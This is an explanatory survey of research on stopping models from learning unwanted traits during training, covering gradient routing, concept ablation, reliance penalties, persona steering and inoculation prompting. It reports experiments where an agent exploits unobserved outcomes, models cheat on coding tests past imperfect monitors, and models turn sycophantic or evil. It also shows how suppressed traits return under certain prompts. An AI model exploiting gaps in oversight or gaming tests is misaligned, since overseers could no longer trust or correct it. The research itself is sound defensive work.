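Cloud and colleagues used a 5 × 5 gridworld to show how a model trained by reinforcement learning can exploit missing labels. An agent starts on a random square and moves one square at a time. One square holds a diamond, which the agent should reach, and another holds a ghost, which it should avoid. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps.

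The trainer can identify only some outcomes. At the start of each episode, the diamond and the ghost are each observable with probability $p$, the oversight level. If the agent reaches an unobservable square, the trainer knows only that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are observable.

Under ordinary reward training, the agent lost a point for reaching an observed ghost and gained one for reaching anything else, including an unobserved ghost. Shorter paths earned more. The best strategy was therefore to walk to the ghost whenever it was unobserved and closer than the diamond, and the agent learned approximately that. The trainer can't fix this by changing the size of the penalty, because the penalty never applies to unobserved ghosts.

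Filtering also failed at oversight levels below 40%. When the researchers trained only on episodes whose outcome they knew, the agent never learned the right behaviour, however long they trained it. These episodes weren't a representative sample, because whether the researchers knew an episode's outcome depended on where the agent had gone.

Cloud and colleagues built the routed agent from two expert networks, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a third network, the gate, that mixed the experts' outputs. They rewarded diamonds and ghosts equally. When they could identify the outcome, they updated only the expert for that outcome and trained the gate to favour that expert. Otherwise they updated everything as usual. After training, they fixed the gate so only the diamond expert was active.

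This agent performed fairly well with only 1% oversight. With 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. It had no incentive to exploit missing labels, because the labels never affected its reward.

The diamond expert almost never headed for a ghost, but it didn't steer around one that was on the shortest path to the diamond. At 10% oversight, an agent trained on a truly random sample of fully labelled episodes needed three to four times as much training to match the routed agent, but eventually overtook it.

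The gate complicates the case for absorption. In unlabelled episodes, it largely determined which expert acted and therefore which expert learned. It had been trained to make that choice on labelled episodes, so it worked somewhat like a classifier that fills in missing labels. With the gate fixed at an equal mix of the two experts, the experts specialised early in training, but on average the specialisation faded. Routing alone didn't produce lasting separation here, and the gate without routing wasn't reliable either.

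### When the missing labels have something in common

In the Spanish and GRAM experiments, the researchers hid labels at random, so the labelled data contains every kind of forget text, and each unlabelled document closely resembles some labelled ones. But real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous advice in everyday language, and the removable part may have learned nothing useful for predicting those kinds.

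Suppose $w_2$ in the two-weight network has reached 0.9 on the labelled examples, but only half of that carries over to the kind of example that the classifier misses. The removable part then supplies 0.45 of the required output. The two parts split the remaining error of 0.55 equally, so the retained part ends up supplying 0.275, compared with 0.05 when everything carries over. If nothing carries over, it supplies 0.5, the same as without routing.

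Shilov and colleagues also pretrained a model on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own classifier to make the labelling errors more realistic. The model trained with SGTM lost some knowledge of medicine and chemistry. This suggests that absorption depends on the similarity between texts, and similar texts can include ones that the developer wants the model to learn from.

Ward and colleagues tested systematic gaps most directly, using reinforcement learning on pretrained models with monitors that always missed certain kinds of misbehaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the monitor could recognise only one of three kinds, yet deleting the removable adapter reduced all three to nearly zero. Routing doesn't penalise the kind that the monitor recognises, and that kind already earned full reward, so the others could add little reward. They hardly appeared in training, which left almost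 nothing to absorb, so absorption probably doesn't explain the result.

This can't explain all of the results. In some of the small test environments, undetected misbehaviour kept appearing throughout training, but routing still reduced it. In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples are fixed in advance, so the model can't avoid the undetected ones.

Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. They labelled a random 20% of the cheating examples. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model with the same two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80% of them.

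The same experiment gives some evidence that smaller errors are not the whole explanation. The researchers also trained the removable adapter on the labelled examples first, froze it, and then trained the other adapter on the rest. A frozen adapter can reduce the error on unlabelled cheating, but it can't take a share of the updates. Routing did better than this method. However, the researchers ran each method only once, and the differences between methods were much less clear without the prompt to cheat.

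Another result suggests that absorption was not the only mechanism. The original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks when told to, and so did a model fine-tuned only on honest examples. Absorption could at best stop the retained adapter from learning to cheat, which would leave the rate near 30%, but the routed model's rate was zero. The removable adapter may have raised the probability of cheating even on honest training examples, so that the retained adapter learned to lower it. Deleting the removable adapter would then leave only the lowering effect. The equivalent in the two-weight network is an honest example with a target of 0, which drives $w_1$ below zero when $w_2$ is already 0.9.

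Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments on small models, the gradient norms of the two adapters did not separate as strongly as those Shilov and colleagues reported. They also warn that routing can fail to remove misbehaviour if what the removable adapter learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. Roland and colleagues think absorption is the likely reason for GRAM's advantage with half the labels, but say they haven't investigated it directly.

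A more demanding pretraining test would hide the labels of an entire subtopic. For example, researchers could label every virology paper except those on coronaviruses, then measure how much knowledge of coronaviruses remains in the core after they delete the module. If routing beats filtering only when labels are missing at random, it offers little protection against the documents a classifier is most likely to miss.

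## How can a model be trained not to use a particular concept?

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from certain examples, so the developer has to know which examples those are. Some unwanted concepts run through all the data, such as the background in photographs of birds. A developer can then find the direction that represents the concept in the network's activations, and either delete it during training or penalise the network for basing its output on it. Researchers have tried these methods on image classifiers and in fine-tuning language models, but none of the experiments below involve pretraining a language model.

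### Deleting a direction

Concept ablation projects out a concept direction $v$ of length one by replacing an activation $z$ with $z - (z \cdot v)\,v$ in every forward pass. Suppose $z = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $z \cdot v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the ablation subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. An activation of $(5, 5)$, which differs from $(2, 1)$ only along $v$, also becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the later layers receive the same input for both. The error signal passes back through the same projection and also loses its component along $v$.

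A classifier with two activations, one for the type of bird and one for the background, shows how ablation changes learning. Each activation is 1 for water and −1 for land. The output is $w_1 \cdot \text{bird} + w_2 \cdot \text{background}$, and the target is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If bird and background always match in the training photographs, ordinary training that starts with both weights at 0 ends with both at 0.5. A waterbird on land then gets an output of 0, which favors neither class. If the developer ablates the background activation during training, $w_1$ rises to 1 and $w_2$ stays at 0. A waterbird on land then gets an output of 1, even after the developer switches the ablation off.

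This works because $w_2$ started at 0. Ablation stops $w_2$ from changing in either direction, as Fel and colleagues point out for linear classifiers in general. If the model already used the background before fine-tuning, with $w_2$ at 0.3, the weight is still 0.3 at the end, and a waterbird on land gets only 0.7 once the ablation is off. Concept ablation is therefore better suited to keeping a model from learning to use a concept than to making it stop using one it already relies on.

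### Which direction to delete

The two usual ways of finding $v$, training a probe and taking the difference of means, can give quite different answers. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two activations when present and subtracts 1 when absent, while something unrelated, such as sentence length, adds a random amount $n$ to both. A probe trained to detect the concept will learn to subtract the second activation from the first, because $n$ then cancels out. The difference of means points along the first activation alone, because only that activation's average depends on the concept.

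| What the developer removes | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(n+1,\; n)$ | $(n-1,\; n)$ |
| The probe's direction | $(n+0.5,\; n+0.5)$ | $(n-0.5,\; n-0.5)$ |
| The difference of means | $(0,\; n)$ | $(0,\; n)$ |

The probe detects the concept better, but deleting its direction leaves half of the concept's effect in each activation. Borrowing terms from neuroimaging, Fel and colleagues call the difference of means the *pattern* and the probe's direction the *filter*. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the filter is the best direction for reading the concept. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the pattern, so the two point the same way only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions.

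When Fel and colleagues penalised a bird classifier for relying on the background, its accuracy on the hardest group of pictures depended on how they found the direction representing the background. Accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means, about 80% with a logistic probe, and 61–63% with a probe fitted by least squares. A probe may find a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so the classifier can still use the background directions that vary a lot.

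Another source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of thousands. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activations. Fel and colleagues recommend using the decoder direction because it acts as a pattern. The features are unlabelled, so someone has to decide which are unwanted. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a model of medical text, while blocking some of these features. Blocking features that reflected artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

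### Removing everything a linear probe could find

A concept may be readable along several directions. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this case. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. In the table above, both activations are still higher when the concept is present, so a second classifier would detect it. Projecting out that direction too would remove the concept, but also $n$, leaving only zeros.

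The damage is less drastic with thousands of dimensions, but each round of INLP still removes some unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference of means as ways to remove gender from word vectors. The single projection was about as good at preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender, and it changed the similarities between other words less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

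*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a concept in one step. Among the linear methods that achieve this, it changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared change. With $\mu$ as the mean activation, the formula is

$$z' = z - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (z - \mu)$$

Reading from the right, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that carries the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. In effect, it uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, LEACE turns both $(n+1, n)$ and $(n-1, n)$ into $(n, n)$, so it keeps the unrelated $n$ in the first coordinate, whereas plain projection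 deletes it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE and plain projection are equivalent when the activations have a mean of zero, equal variances and no correlations.

A developer can fit LEACE on a labelled sample and then apply it to unlabelled text, which makes it practical to use during training. It guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear classifier may still do so.

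### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The best-known use of ablation in training language models is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. They applied it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes CAFT, which projects unwanted directions out of a model's activations during fine-tuning and leaves the model unmodified at test time. The directions come from either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. With directions from principal component analysis, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold on a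 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

Drake and Eberstadt's proposed explanation is that pretrained models already have a direction for something like a villainous persona, and moving along it makes insecure code slightly easier to predict. Because a small LoRA adapter has limited capacity, training uses this shortcut, and the persona then affects other answers too. Ablating the direction removes the shortcut, so the adapter has to learn the coding habit without the persona.

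*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and ablated a persona direction in every forward pass. The share of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned to write insecure code. Ablating a random direction left the share at 4.4%, so the improvement did not come from disrupting the activations in general.

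Drake and Eberstadt warn against assuming that removing the direction works in general. When they fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice and subtracted a fixed multiple of the persona direction during training, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. Projection may behave differently, because training can cancel a fixed subtraction by increasing the activations' component along the persona direction, while projection removes that component whatever its size.

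A broader comparison is less favourable to CAFT. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in nine set-ups, each with one trait to learn and another to avoid. In one set-up, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French on every subject without becoming misaligned. This is a harder test than checking for misalignment alone, because a method that stops the model from generalising will also stop it from answering in French on other subjects.

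Riché and colleagues found that, on average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the wanted and unwanted traits than either preventative steering or a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training. They were proposing a competing method, and their confidence intervals are wide. Still, CAFT's tenfold reduction in misalignment is less impressive if the method also suppresses some of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

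### Penalising reliance on a concept

Developers often don't need to delete a concept entirely. A program that screens job applications can be allowed to register an applicant's gender as long as the score doesn't depend on it. A chatbot has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish *reliance* (whether the output depends on a concept) from *expression* (how much the concept appears in the model's outputs or activations). The chatbot should rely on its recognition of harm without expressing harm in its answers.

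To reduce reliance, they keep the activation intact and add this penalty to the task loss, with weight $\lambda$:

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $\nu$ measures how much the output $s(z)$ depends on the concept. Squaring makes dependence in either direction costly. Three of the measures they tested are:

| Measure | Formula for $\nu$ | Question it answers |
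|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\nabla s(z) \cdot v$ | How fast would the output change if the concept changed slightly? |
| Gradient × Input | $(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)(z \cdot v)$ | How much does the concept contribute to this output? |
| Shuffle | $s(z_{\text{swap}}) - s(z)$ | How much does the output change if the concept's value comes from another example? |

In Shuffle, $z_{\text{swap}}$ is $z$ with its component along $v$ replaced by that of another example. Suppose both weights of the bird classifier are 0.5, and a photograph with an unusual amount of water has a bird activation of 1 and a background activation of 2. Gradient is then 0.5, and Gradient × Input is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If Shuffle replaces the background activation with −1, the output falls from 1.5 to 0, a change of −1.5. All three measures are zero when the background weight $w_2$ is zero.

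Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear output and fixed activations, all their penalties lead to the same solutions if the task can be solved equally well without the concept. Unlike ablation, a penalty also reduces a weight that starts at 0.3. The two gradient measures need second derivatives, which ordinary software computes with a second backward pass.

The measures differ when the layers below are also trained. Gradient × Input contains the factor $z \cdot v$, so training can reduce the penalty by representing the concept less strongly instead of using it less. Blocking the gradient through that factor prevents this.

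### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues tested the penalties on their own version of Waterbirds, a standard set of composite images in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They combined 2,066 training birds with photographs of places so that every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

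They started from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown once on water and once on land. When they trained the whole model, they recomputed the direction every 100 steps, because the model could otherwise shift to representing the background along a direction that the penalty didn't cover.

Without intervention, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. A classifier that used only the background would get every mismatched picture wrong, so this one had also learned something about the birds. Penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

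Whether the penalties outperformed ablation depended on which parts of the model were trained. When the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only a classifier on top, the penalties reached more than 94%, and the ablation methods projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well. When they trained the whole model and intervened at block 9, an intermediate layer, the penalties did better than the ablation methods. Shuffle reached 93.8% and Gradient × Input reached 85.9%.

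The 64 pairs supplied the information that the training labels lacked, because they show the mismatches between bird and background that are missing from the training set. The pairs didn't need labels for the type of bird, but the developer had to know that the background was the problem and be able to vary it independently of the bird.

In a test on chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues relied less on knowing the problem in advance. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and in the 1,152 training images every patient with the condition had a chest drain, while no other patient did. A language model looked at the features of a sparse autoencoder and rated how likely each was to be a false clue. The researchers used the highest-rated features to sort images and build a set of eight directions to penalise.

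Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result. The language model was given no labels for drains, but the 600 images used to estimate the directions came from a pool that the researchers had balanced by drain and disease. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

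Penalties can also depend on context. For pictures of English springer spaniels, the researchers trained a classifier to rely on the dog's tongue when it was visible and on its ears otherwise. They applied each penalty only when a feature of the model indicated the relevant context.

### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

The main language-model test used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training method that trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For OLMo 3, an open model, the chosen replies came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Blank and colleagues had already found that this DPO training makes OLMo 3 considerably more sycophantic.

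The cause is hard to find in the data. A language model judge marked fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than chosen. The suspected cause is that DPO teaches the difference between the two Qwen models that wrote the replies, and the larger one is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller.

To measure sycophancy, Fel and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question, challenged its answer with a line such as "That's incorrect", and counted how often it changed its answer. They estimated the sycophancy direction from 4,706 such conversations in which the model had first answered correctly. It switched to a wrong answer in 2,217 of them. During DPO, they penalised the model whenever its preference for the chosen reply depended on that direction.

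With the Gradient × Input penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model kept almost all the benchmark gains from DPO, and its sycophancy stayed close to the level before DPO. Removing 30,000 suspect training pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, changes to the reward and a prompt asking for sycophancy all gave about the same trade-off as lowering the learning rate, which means they reduced sycophancy mostly by reducing learning. Preventative steering did moderately well. The Gradient × Input penalty also worked on 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, although the 32-billion result is less certain because DPO alone had raised that model's sycophancy less.

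Shuffle, the best penalty at block 9 in the bird experiment, failed here. Fel and colleagues suspect that Shuffle needs some trace of the behaviour in individual examples, while Gradient × Input changes the direction of the updates. If so, a developer can't assume that a penalty that works on one problem will work on another.

The test of sycophancy was also narrow. The direction and the measurement came from the same kind of conversation, a quiz followed by a challenge, so the result is little evidence about other forms of flattery, such as praising a bad essay. Fel and colleagues developed the penalties and ran all these comparisons themselves.

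### Why long training is harder

Fel and colleagues argue that these interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining. After a concept is ablated, using it would still improve task performance, and the earlier layers can learn to represent it in directions that the ablation doesn't remove. They show that in a simple linear model with a fixed projection, training to convergence fully restores the model's original reliance on the concept.

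Stopping early helps only if permitted features can largely replace the concept. Suppose these features explain 90% of the concept's variation. The model first recovers most of its lost performance by using both the concept and the permitted features, and only later shifts weight back to the concept. If the developer stops at the best moment, the model has recovered all but about 2% of the performance lost to the ablation, and its reliance on the concept is 53% of the original level. If the concept were unrelated to the permitted features, reliance would be back to 86% by the time the model had recovered that much performance. Pretraining lasts far longer than fine-tuning, so a network pretrained with a fixed projection would have much more time to rebuild what the developer removed.

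## Why can adding an unwanted trait during training stop a model from learning it?

When a developer ablates a concept during training, the model can still gain by representing it another way. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model gains less from learning the trait itself. The developer then stops adding it when people use the model. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tuning already pretrained chat models, usually with LoRA adapters.

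### Computing a persona vector

The direction that the developer adds is called a persona vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of the work by Chen and colleagues, describes an automated procedure that needs only the name of a trait, such as "evil", "sycophancy" or "hallucination", and a description of it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed the same recipe and spell out the steps:

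1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once after the instruction "You are an evil assistant" and once after "You are a helpful assistant".
2. Another language model scores each answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. At each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of the evil answers and subtract the average for the helpful ones.

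The result is a difference of means, but unlike the directions in the previous section, it is not rescaled. Adding it once therefore shifts the activations by the average difference between evil and helpful answers. As a check, Chen and colleagues added the evil vector to an ordinary model during text generation, and the model began to talk about unethical acts.

### Supplying the trait during fine-tuning

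Preventative steering adds $\epsilon v$ to the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer for every token. Here $v$ is the persona vector and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. The vector stays fixed while the optimiser updates the model.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, which is how far it has learned to shift its own activations along $v$, and steering adds a further shift of $\epsilon$. If a total shift of 1 fits the evil training answers best, we can write the loss as $\tfrac12(w + \epsilon - 1)^2$. Without steering, training raises $w$ from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, the vector supplies the whole shift, so the gradient is zero and $w$ stays at 0. The model therefore has no learned shift toward evil when the developer removes the vector.

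The original explanation is that adding evil to the model during training means it no longer needs to become evil itself to fit the data. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine.

Chen and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using training sets that induce bad traits. Training on one set, which consisted of wrong answers to maths questions, made a model evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Preventative steering limited all three traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad academic test. Fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model generated text also reduced the traits, but it lowered MMLU scores.

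### New facts, harmless data and refusals

Teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more. Before training, the model had no reason to produce either a true statement about last month's news or an invented one, so training it to produce the first can encourage the second. The developers of preventative steering tested whether it could prevent the invented statements while still letting the model learn the true ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations, and set both kinds of steering just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

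| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Subtracting the vector after training | 37% |

So preventative steering cost the model some of the new knowledge, but much less than the alternative did.

They also tried steering on harmless medical answers. Evil stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from modest starting levels to about zero. In the one-weight model, a total shift of 0 fits harmless answers best, so steering at strength $\epsilon$ drives $w$ to $-\epsilon$. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MMLU tests knowledge and would not detect most changes in a model's behavior.

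Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked at one such behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated or sycophantic answers while steering at strengths from 0 to 3. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded changed a great deal with the hallucination vector:

| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strength 3 |
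|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Hallucination stayed at 70% or above on every model, so the vector did more to restore refusals than to prevent the trait it was made for. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the refusals, since the same models complied far less often after training on sycophantic answers. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that varied with the model and the test. On Llama, it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%, but each figure comes from a single run, so a change that small could be noise.

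The weak effect on hallucination is hard to reconcile with the experiment on new facts, where steering removed the increase in hallucination entirely. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on hallucinations, whereas in the earlier experiment steering was applied at all layers and the training data were true statements.

### Reversing the gradient

According to the vaccine explanation, steering relieves the pressure on the model to learn the trait. Grant and colleagues measured this pressure directly, mostly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 strongly evil answers. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the model's evil score to 91.7 out of 100, while steering at strength 2 during training limited it to 33.3.

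At layer 20, where they added the vector, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream and took the cosine between the negative gradient and the evil vector. A positive cosine means that gradient descent would make the activations more evil, and a negative one means it would make them less evil. Before training, the average was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it. Cosines between vectors with thousands of dimensions are usually small. So steering at this strength reverses the pressure toward evil rather than just removing it.

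The one-weight model also overshoots when the dose is too large. With $\epsilon = 2$, the total shift starts at 2, which is 1 more than fitting the data requires, so training pushes $w$ down to −1 to compensate. After the developer removes the vector, the model is less evil than it was at the start. Grant and colleagues found a similar overshoot in the real model. After steered training, its own activations lay further from evil along the vector than the original model's.

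The loss fits this picture too. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss as the strength increases is the sum of the gradients along the vector over all token positions:

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v$$

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the gradient changes sign, which was about 0.75. Beyond that point the vector makes the training answers harder to predict, yet protection keeps improving:

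| Strength | Evil score after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

If adding the trait worked only by relieving the pressure to learn it, a strength near 0.75 should work best. The one-weight model also predicts complete protection at the strength that fits the data, but the real model still became quite evil at strength 1, so it must have learned much of the trait in ways that the single vector didn't cover.

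To test whether the reversal matters, Grant and colleagues edited the gradient at every layer and token for one epoch, without changing the forward pass. They made the gradient's component along the evil vector point away from evil, made it point towards evil, or removed it.

| Training data | Unedited | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
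| Normal answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Doing the same along a random direction had almost no effect. The sign of the gradient along this one direction can therefore determine whether the model becomes evil, even when it is trained on harmless data.

The last column shows that the model becomes evil even when the component is deleted and nothing pushes the activations along the evil vector. The errors on the training answers remain, and the network can reduce them through other directions. A zero gradient along the vector therefore does not protect the model. Protection requires either actively pushing the activations the other way or shrinking the errors.

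The forced edits are much cruder than steering. Forcing the gradient towards evil cut the model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and after three passes in either direction the model produced strings of words like "to" and "them". The reversal also explains only part of steering's effect. When Grant and colleagues deleted the component during steered training, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90. Something that nobody has identified provides the rest of the protection.

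Strong steering also stops the model from learning traits unrelated to evil. In one test, the evil answers were written entirely in capitals, a harmless habit that the model was supposed to pick up. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals, and steering at strength 2 produced 50.8%. At strength 3 and above, the model barely became evil, but it didn't learn the capitals either.

### Asking for the trait in words

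Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to the prompt. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then removes the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that passes the tests without solving the problem. When every training prompt included an instruction to hard-code the answers, the models learned to program but mostly didn't learn to cheat on the tests.

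Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the reasoning into a formula. Let $p_{\text{neutral}}$ be the probability that the model, before fine-tuning, gives a certain answer after a neutral prompt, and let $p_{\text{inoc}}$ be the probability after the inoculation prompt. On a log scale, the inoculation prompt makes the answer more likely by

$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{inoc}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}$$

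Suppose training raises the probability of a cheating answer to 0.4, and that probability starts at 0.01 with a neutral prompt and 0.2 with the inoculation prompt. With the neutral prompt, training has to raise the log-probability by $\log 40$, about 3.7. The inoculation prompt already raises it by $A = \log 20$, about 3.0, so training only has to add the remaining 0.7.

This explanation predicts that prompts which bring out a behaviour more strongly should better prevent the model from learning it, and Wichers and colleagues found a noisy correlation between the two. It also predicts that inoculation prompting will fail when no prompt can bring the behaviour out. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model with no chat training. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest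 methods in these tests, while preventative steering did well in two of the three. Their own method replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They train this adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. This suppressed the trait at least partly in all three cases, because it requires only that an adapter can learn the trait.

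Prompts and vectors affect training differently. In the tests by Grant and colleagues, three evil prompts used in rotation protected Qwen about as well as steering at strength 2, with a final score of 31.6. But the prompts lowered the loss on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 41%, while steering increased the loss to 3.97. The prompts brought the gradient's component along the evil vector only to about zero, and their effect on the gradient was spread over more directions than steering's. When the researchers deleted that component, the prompts protected the model just as well as before.

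The lower loss fits the formula from Bergen and colleagues but doesn't show which directions in the network the prompts protect. The steering result is also less of a contradiction than it seems. A random vector of the same length raised the loss almost as much, to 3.94, so general disruption may be hiding a drop in loss on the few words that express evil, which Grant and colleagues didn't measure separately.

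### Does the model learn the trait but tie it to the cue?

A less favorable explanation is that the model could be learning the trait in full, but also learning to show it only when the added vector or prompt is present. This is possible because every training example contains the same vector or prompt, and every test leaves it out.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and look for it in seven experimental set-ups. Fixed prompts unrelated to the unwanted trait, such as a fact about the planet Venus, sometimes suppressed the trait too. When the researchers rephrased the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that no fixed wording could act as a cue, wanted traits often came back, but in most set-ups so did some unwanted ones. They still think inoculation prompting, when it works well, relies mainly on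 real inoculation, but they couldn't say how much of the effect was conditionalization.

If any cue could stop a model from learning the trait, irrelevant vectors and prompts should work as well as relevant ones. Grant and colleagues tested several. The table gives the evil score as a share of the score without any defence.

| Added during training | Share of evil remaining |
|---|---|
| Evil vector, strength 2 | 36% |
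| Sycophancy vector, same length | 95% |
| Random vector, same length | 98% |
| Evil prompts, three in rotation | 34% |
| Sycophancy prompts | 66% |
| Neutral instructions | 95% |
| Random sentences | 97% |

Riché and colleagues got a similar result with adapters. A random adapter did no better than ordinary training. One trained on an unrelated trait helped a little, which may be due to conditionalization.

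These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, in which the content of the cue doesn't matter. They are weaker evidence against a version in which an evil prompt is a better cue for evil than a random sentence. For steering, better evidence comes from training a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues first made a model strongly evil, then continued training it on evil answers. It ended 61 points less evil with steering at strength 2 than without steering. Learning a new rule about the vector shouldn't reduce a trait the model already showed without the vector, whereas a reversed gradient would.

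The three evil prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points in the same test, so inoculation prompting lacks this defence. It also works better with a single fixed prompt than with several, as expected if conditionalization is at work. On sycophantic data, the average score was 5.6 after training with one prompt, 41.1 with three in rotation and 94.1 with none. Both methods depend partly on context, since most of the remaining evil disappeared with either method when the researchers tested the model with a different system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) from the one used in training.

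Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed how easily a prompt can bring back a trait that inoculation had suppressed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that teaches it to answer as Hitler when a question asks for a certain format, and added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most of the runs they analysed, but repeating the inoculation prompt after training raised it to almost 100%. Similar prompts, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!", often brought the trait back too, as did one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

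In Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the suppressed behaviour returned most strongly when a prompt produced activations close to those from the inoculated training. Similarity of activations predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning. This evidence is only correlational. But if similar activations do cause the behaviour to return, removing a steering vector wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a prompt might shift the activations in a similar way.

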